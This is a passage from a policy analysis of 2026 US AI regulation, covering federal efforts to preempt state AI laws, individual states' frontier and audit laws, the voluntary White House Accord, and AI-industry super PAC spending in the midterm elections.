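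None of this is law. Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September, but in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November and a combined bill on the House floor in December, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By then the House Science Committee had cleared eleven bills made from other parts of the June draft, but none had reached the floor. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Keith (2026), *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

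With Democrats in charge of both chambers, a ceiling is unlikely to come to a vote, but a floor would also be hard to pass. It gives companies no uniform rule, so Republicans who would accept audits in exchange for preemption lose their reason to agree, and a bill still needs some of their votes to get past a filibuster. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers that companies police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the September conference where Obernolte spoke that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on those. Until Congress acts, companies that want relief from a state's AI law have to ask the courts, the Trump administration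 or the state itself.

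## Preemption by executive order and the response of the states

President Trump tried to give companies such relief with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on December 11, 2025. He complained that 50 sets of state rules burden startups, that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Until Congress set a national standard, he wanted federal agencies to restrain the states through lawsuits, a public list of objectionable laws, conditions on grants and new federal policies.

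None of these tools lets a president cancel a state law, and an agency's rules can override one only when Congress has given the agency power to make those rules. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler of EPIC wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, concluded that the order gives the Justice Department no new powers and makes no state law easier to challenge. Section 8 of the order is consistent with this, since it told Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. That proposal became the White House framework of March 2026.

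### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

Section 3 of the order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department could already sue states, so the order added staff and made these challenges a priority. The order suggested two legal theories, and both face difficulties.

One theory for challenging state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them excessively. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of those farmers were elsewhere. The same reasoning would probably help an AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike.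 The other theory is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the task force may use any other legal basis. Free speech is probably the most promising, because a law that makes developers publish information compels them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against part of a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. But companies can bring that claim without the task force.

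Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9. The Justice Department was the only department to meet its deadline under the order, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. The department sued over Colorado's act, as did xAI. In August 2026 the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view of a case between other parties.

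The Minnesota filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance, reported by ABC News in June, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The order's child safety exemption applies only to the bill Trump wanted from Congress, so it never bound the task force.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. But Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, had already merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of October 13, and the new body took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the new body's six functions, most of which concern coordinating investigations and the misuse of AI by foreign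 states and criminals. Civil lawsuits are part of one function. The department can still sue states, but it no longer has an office dedicated solely to those suits.

### The list of onerous laws

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. At a minimum the list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could cover every frontier law the states have passed, since publishing safety plans and reporting incidents are central to all of them.

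The department needs little legal authority to publish a list that only states its opinion and would have little legal effect. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep complying with state laws, because a listed law would stay in force until the Justice Department sued and a court granted an injunction. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, nevertheless asked the department to list particular laws.

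Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had missed the deadline, and the Washington Legal Foundation found in June that the department still had not published the list. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's federal attempts to override state law and mentioned the order, the White House framework and a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but no list. The delay matters because two of the order's other tools depend on the list.

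### Broadband money

The order's most concrete threat was to withhold money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program of 2021, the same broadband grants that Cruz had tried to use against state AI laws. Section 5 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program, to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the funds left after construction "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." NTIA expects $21 billion to remain, partly because the Trump administration pushed down building costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States hope to spend it on job training, telehealth and similar projects.

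The 2021 statute lets NTIA set terms for the grants, but the Supreme Court requires that Congress make such conditions clear, that they relate to the program's purpose, and that they not be so heavy that a state has no real choice. The statute does not mention state AI laws. Trump's order addressed the purpose requirement by telling NTIA to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband, but a judge might find the connection weak. Section 5 of the order also told all federal agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one while the grant lasted.

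A condition of this kind can have real force once it is in a contract. In October 2026 consumer advocates urged Governor Newsom to reject $1.42 billion in BEAD money because one of its terms, Condition 50, bars states from enforcing some price and net neutrality rules against companies that receive grants. Keith (2026), in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*, describes an analysis finding that the restriction can extend to those companies' service outside grant-funded areas. Condition 50 does not concern AI, but it shows the kind of condition NTIA could have written about state AI laws and so far has not.

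NTIA kept postponing its decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that guidance on the remaining money would come within a couple of months, and in June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for the summer. On September 3 the agency assigned some of the money to a new round of construction and put off its other decisions, including which states would lose money because of their AI laws. The next day it said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of September six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed the Commerce Department to release the rules (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

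### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 told its chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs. For example, a lender's model might predict defaults accurately but reject one group of applicants more often than another, and a state law against discriminatory results might lead the developer to adjust the scores. Under the administration's theory, the adjusted scores would be false, so a developer that sold them as accurate would be deceiving its customers. Since the developer could not obey both laws, the state law would have to yield.

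A court could reject this argument on several grounds. A developer can often reduce such a gap without making any output false, for example by dropping a variable that adds little accuracy. It can also tell customers about the adjustment so that they are not deceived. The FTC Act has no clause expressly overriding state law, and states have long enforced stricter consumer laws alongside it. A policy statement only gives an agency's reading of a statute, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

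The FTC missed its March deadline too. On July 1 its two commissioners, both Republicans, voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Colorado had already repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the FTC on July 31 that it had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and no court had considered it.

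Section 6 told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the order's most direct threat to frontier laws, because those laws consist mainly of reporting and disclosure duties. But no statute expressly gives the FCC power over AI developers, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list.

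### Legal effect and deterrent effect

By December 2026 no court or agency had displaced a state law under the order. The order could still have worked as a threat if legislators dropped bills because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of money. Casey Mock had predicted this when he read the draft.

The sums were large enough to worry a state legislature. An equal split of the $21 billion among the program's 56 states and territories would give each $375 million, many times what the Senate's moratorium would have offered. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million pending. If its legislators saw a 10 percent chance of losing that money over an AI law, the expected loss would be about $20 million.

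However, a threat works only if complying avoids the penalty. Because NTIA withheld its guidance from everyone, a state that had passed no AI law had no more access to the money in September than Illinois or California did. Legislators also could not look up which laws would count as onerous. The uncertainty may have made some of them more cautious, but it also made the threat easier to dismiss. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the Illinois audit bill, told reporters, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent."

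Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) offers some evidence that federal preemption efforts deterred states. By the middle of 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press suggests that fewer states may have passed laws because of these efforts, though the number of laws did not fall dramatically. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four states in the ten-state drop. Others had passed laws in 2025 and may have seen no need for another. The cases where individual states retreated are more informative, because we can see who wanted the change and when.

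### Colorado

Colorado enacted the first general state AI law in 2024. It required developers and users of systems that make important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but told legislators that he had "reservations" and feared it would hamper innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In an August 2025 special session, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026.

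On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, Polis signed a replacement. The new law focuses on automated decisions that seriously affect people and relies mainly on notifying them. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

The order could not have caused the governor's doubts in 2024 or the delay of August 2025, since both came before it. Technology companies and other employers had lobbied against the law from the start, and Polis sympathized with them. The lawsuits may explain the timing of the rewrite and some of its terms. With a June deadline approaching, the law's defenders had to justify the expense of going to court to defend a statute that their own governor disliked. The federal theories are weak, so the defenders might have won, but a settlement on weaker terms was available immediately. Local opposition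 would probably have weakened the law anyway, and the federal suits gave that opposition another argument.

Texas supports this interpretation. A Texas bill from December 2024 resembled Colorado's original act, but the law that took effect in January 2026 is much narrower, and the National Law Review does not consider it a true general AI law. Legislators narrowed it months before Trump signed the December 2025 order, and without a federal lawsuit. But Trump had issued an order favoring deregulation in January 2025, so they already knew what he wanted.

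Colorado's experience also weakens the assumption that enacted safeguards are hard to remove. Veto points don't protect an existing law when the governor and legislative majorities want to change it. The 2024 act never took effect, so passing it early gave Colorado's residents no protection.

### Utah

Federal pressure is easier to see in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican in a Republican-controlled legislature, withdrew his transparency bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House had called the bill "unfixable."

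The president's known opposition counted against the Utah bill, but the order itself could not have stopped it, because the Justice Department cannot sue over a bill that has not become law. Republican legislators who ignore the White House risk losing colleagues' votes and facing a primary opponent, risks that Democrats in Illinois do not face. Companies may also have lobbied in Utah, but the White House's objection is on record and would probably have been enough on its own. That objection may indirectly reflect the industry's influence, because the administration hosts AI executives and takes their advice.

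Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill, so the withdrawal now looks like a postponement. According to Keith, Utah legislators are considering mandatory independent audits, but they worry about expanding government and about conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. If they add audits, the second bill will be stricter than the one the White House opposed, and it would still need the votes of Republicans who accepted the first bill's withdrawal.

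### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act just over a week after Trump signed his order. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul agreed to sign only if legislators promised to amend the law, a common practice in New York. The agreed version drops the ban on risky releases, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

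The cuts brought New York's law close to California's SB 53, which weakens the complaint that state rules conflict. California had also moved from a broader bill, SB 1047, to a narrower one, SB 53. Hochul could look to that precedent, and developers had been asking states to match SB 53. The executive order had no visible effect on the outcome, since she signed the kind of law it was meant to discourage.

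Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws it builds on by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. It also requires developers to report safety incidents and forbids them to punish employees who report risks. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, with Republicans voting for it despite the president's order. By mid-August it was law, and the law firm Taft had added it to its national list of AI statutes, which Mondaq's *Big Long List Of AI Laws* describes.

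Illinois requires an auditor to check whether frontier developers follow their own plans, a requirement that California's legislature had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. An audit doesn't ensure that the plan is good, and the law doesn't go as far as the release standard in SB 1047. Still, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a duty that no state had imposed on frontier developers before, six months after the president threatened states for imposing such duties.

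Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed them. In 2026 supporters returned with SB 5, an online safety bill that covers companion chatbots, AI in hiring and social media feeds for minors, and imposes some duties on frontier developers. CCIA, an industry group, opposed the bill at a hearing on March 4. On May 7 it publicly asked Lamont for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment," as Broadband Breakfast reports, but he signed the bill.

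Governor Lamont, who had blocked two earlier bills, approved a third over a trade group's written objection. That counts against a strong form of the Blocking premise, but the third bill added provisions on child safety and chatbots, which gave him popular reasons to sign. The exemptions in the federal proposals were similarly meant to win over governors and parents.

Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties also asked congressional leaders on September 24 for mandatory safety testing, public findings about incidents and a ban on federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Minnesota's Keith Ellison joined them while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging his state's nudification ban, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The November elections then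 gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress as a result.

### Counting state bills

Totals of state AI bills and laws, one measure of whether states are retreating, show rapid growth. The trade group BSA counted 191 AI bills in state legislatures by September 2023 and almost 700 in 2024, and CCIA's count for 2025 was higher still. Stanford University's AI Index counts 49 enacted laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy Send Letter to Department of Commerce Secretary*, from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, quotes the two representatives' figure of 145 for 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of the legislatures, found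 about 100 measures in 38 states that year.

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 191 by September (BSA) | 49 (AI Index) |
| 2024 | Almost 700 (BSA) | 131 (AI Index); about 100 (implied by the congressmen's letter) |
| 2025 | 1,134 (CCIA) | 131 (CCIA); 145 (the letter); about 100 (National Conference of State Legislatures) |
| 2026 | More than in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | No full-year total; 29 states had enacted at least one by midyear |

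These organizations define an AI law differently, so their figures cannot be combined into a single series. The AI Index counted 131 for 2024 and CCIA counted 131 for 2025, which together would show no growth, while the congressmen's letter reports growth of almost 50 percent between those years. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states acted in 2025, while Tech Policy Press found 46.

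Most of the laws also have little to do with the companies at issue here. Many punish deepfakes, set up study groups or govern how state agencies use AI. Taft's list, which covers only the commercial regulation of AI, had just over 60 entries in August 2026. The lowest figures in the table add up to about 250 laws for 2023 to 2025, so at most about a quarter of the laws regulate AI businesses. Only three states have a law devoted to frontier developers.

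A count of state AI laws also doesn't distinguish laws that strengthen regulation from laws that weaken it. Colorado's 2024 act and the 2026 law that weakened it each add one to the total, and the RAISE Act counts the same as it would have if it had kept its ban on risky releases. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports that nearly every state with a session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, and CCIA expects more in 2027. CCIA has an interest in reporting large numbers because they support its case for a single national rule.

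### The White House Accord

As states added binding rules, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary alternative, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding." He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*).

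The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
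- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

On paper, the third layer resembles the audits in Illinois and those in SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticized two years earlier. Most of the companies evidently found outside checks acceptable so long as no government could compel them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies share no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, decide what the auditor sees and keep the results private. It can also drop the commitment without breaking any rule. The FTC or a state attorney general might bring a deception case against a company that advertised audits it had not carried out, but vague promises are hard to enforce that way.

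The Accord may weaken support for legislation by letting officials say that the problem is already being handled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The Accord may also make legislation easier to pass, since companies that have publicly promised audits can hardly call them impossible. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

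The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies. If the companies agree on a definition before legislators do, a later audit law may adopt it, and auditors would then be testing developers against the developers' own standards.

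## Super PACs as a threat to legislators

While AI companies were promising the White House that they would police themselves, their executives and investors were paying for advertising in the 2026 congressional elections. Most of that money went through super PACs, and it can affect legislation in three ways:

- Replacement: advertising helps defeat a legislator who favors safeguards, or helps elect one who opposes them.
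- Fear: other legislators see what happened to a colleague and drop or soften their own bills.
- Access: the super PAC supports candidates who would win anyway, and they are readier to listen to its donors afterwards.

Donors who want to replace legislators have to spend in close races, because advertising cannot rescue a candidate who starts 30 points behind. Donors who want to frighten legislators need only one or two memorable defeats, and the evidence that this worked is how the other legislators behave afterward. Buying access costs the least per legislator and is the hardest to detect.

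### The crypto industry's model

AI donors copied their method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who wanted strict regulation, and supporting allies and possible allies in both parties. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at $200 million.

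Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake took credit when he lost in 2024. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career" (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the rules it wanted for stablecoins (crypto tokens that track the dollar). Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it.

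The sequence fits the Fear explanation, but it had other possible causes. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so he may have lost because he was a Democrat in Ohio. Republicans had won both chambers and the presidency, and Trump supported the bill. Some of the 18 Democrats may have thought it was a good bill.

Fairshake also bought a lot of access. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spends small sums on near-certain winners to reward loyalty and raise its success rate. A high success rate in easy races makes its threat in hard ones look more credible. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group also tied to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

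Brown ran again in 2026, in the special election for JD Vance's former Senate seat. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to defeat him, nearly five times what they spent on any other race, but he won. Legislators who concluded from the 2024 elections that opposing crypto ends careers now have a reason to doubt it.

### The AI networks

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, closely follows Fairshake's model. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main super PAC with two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors. The network's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist. Duong (2026) calls the crypto and AI networks intertwined because Andreessen Horowitz and its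 executives fund both, and both have spent on some of the same races.

The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. At its launch, it threatened to spend against candidates whose policies would "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Some reports put the couple's total at $50 million, probably because they include the couple's $25 million gift to Trump's super PAC. Smaller donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

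The network announced $140 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million in direct receipts to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Commitments are not yet donations, and the $125 million probably includes money raised by the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. If a committee pays a shell company that then pays the advertising firms, the public may see only the shell company's name.

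Meta concentrates on state elections through its own committees. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and promised them tens of millions of dollars. Campaigns for state legislatures are cheap, so this money could go much further there than in a Senate race. Totals for federal campaign spending don't include it.

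Public First supports stricter safeguards. Its leaders are Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party and an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

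That condition restricts the group less than it may seem to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and save its other donors' money for campaigns. The public cannot check how it divides the two. In one reporting period in 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

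Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC, began in June 2026 with support from technology workers. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, wants to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future, and the group also campaigns for workers' rights. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank at midyear.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for AI election money range from about $50 million to $180 million, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts what companies and executives gave. A Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV Profit after the election, gives each network's overall spending, using Public First's own figures for Public First. Stan cites Molly White's tracker, which covers federal races. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) gives the same tracker's figure for mid-August.

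| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to affiliated super PACs and nonprofits |
| NDTV Profit, November | At least $117 million | Spending by Leading the Future (at least $54 million) and Public First (over $63 million) |
| Stan, November | $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
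| Chenoweth, mid-August | $55.5 million | AI super PAC spending on federal races so far |
| Sledge, late October | $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending on primaries |

The $79 million figure is the best measure of federal campaigning. It is consistent with White's other totals of about $250 million for crypto and AI together and $170 million for crypto, which leave about $80 million for AI. The difference between $79 million and $117 million is probably spending on state races, nonprofit advertising and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which a federal count leaves out.

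These figures are not final, because the last reports before the election covered only the period through October 14 (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

In July, Axios described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, but Public First eventually reported more spending than Leading the Future. By then, a legislator who feared the industry's money could expect the other side to have money too.

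### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, in New York's 12th congressional district. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to take the seat. The following month Leading the Future promised to stop Bores and described its campaign as payback for his work on the bill.

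Alex Bores was a convenient target because he was not an incumbent in Congress, his name was on a law the donors disliked, and legislators elsewhere would notice what happened in Manhattan. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, said such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He thought Leading the Future wanted them to know that it would go after anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input.

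Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First probably spent between $12 million and $15 million for him. One count of Public First's spending is about $15 million, Politico attributes about $12 million to it, and Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for the two main networks together implies about $13 million. Rogelberg's total of $19 million for Bores's side and Politico's of more than $18 million also include other pro-regulation groups.

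Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the June 23 primary with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 percent. These figures, from PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026), cover 94 percent of the ballot scanners.

Lasher could have won without help from the AI industry. He was the favorite, according to Rogelberg. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that Nadler had chosen him as his successor. Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss, also endorsed him. He presented himself as the most experienced candidate, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Gothamist reported that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and another of Lasher's former employers,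 put $10 million into a super PAC for him. Including the attacks on Bores, about $18 million in outside money helped Lasher, close to what outside groups spent for Bores.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, argued that the attacks helped Bores, who he said had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But little-known candidates often start that low in a crowded field, and Bores also had about $15 million of friendly advertising to make him better known. The result is consistent with the attacks having decided the race by moving a little over two points of the vote from Bores to Lasher, or having narrowed it by winning Bores that much of the vote through sympathy.

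The campaign against Bores did not replace him with a candidate more favorable to the industry. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

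The campaign could therefore have succeeded only as a warning. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown that safety advocates could raise money. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". He has a point, since an ambitious state legislator can still see that the author of a frontier AI law ran for Congress and lost.

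### The donors who left

Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Bloomberg reported that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI employees. The New York Times dated the withdrawal to September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. He began a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

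Brockman's missing $25 million would have paid for three more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, but a lack of money did not hold the network back that autumn. It had $34 million in cash in its October reports and finished the election with just over $20 million. Conway's exit may do more damage in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and the group needs to look bipartisan.

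### The results of November 2026

According to the Bloomberg report, Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races that were still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In September the group had announced $2 million in advertising for Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina and three other states that the party usually wins easily. As Senator Darline Graham's position weakened, two linked committees raised their spending on her to $4.8 million. (Bloomberg counts $4.1 million, perhaps because it used earlier filings.) She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana,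 and both lost.

Another pro-AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost. The swing to the Democrats was large enough on its own to explain most of these defeats.

Public First had more success at replacing legislators. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, one of the two Republicans who had asked the Commerce Department to list particular state AI laws as onerous. Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI act, took Evans's seat. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. According to Bloomberg, one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million in North Carolina on Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI and won her primary narrowly.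 The race was close enough that the money could well have mattered. But several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, for whom it had spent $960,000 in the primary.

Guardrails Alliance opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. It also spent against Flint and Buckhout. UA.News reports that the group spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint combined, while the Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $1 million against each.

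The two large networks mostly stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge matched FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. His analysis appeared on October 29, so it missed some of the late money for Graham. Even if all $4.8 million spent on her were added to his figure, contested races would have received about 11 percent of the $79 million, assuming no other late money went to them. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on the primaries and about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

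Leading the Future said that money spent in primaries does more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy. But Sledge's sources, including a researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen, think the companies also realized how unpopular they had become. An endorsement from an AI super PAC helps a candidate less if voters dislike AI.

### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, or 85 percent, but about nine in ten House seats stayed with the same party in November. Anyone who picked 48 House seats at random and supported the party that already held each one would have expected about 43 wins without spending anything, so the group did no better than this simple strategy.

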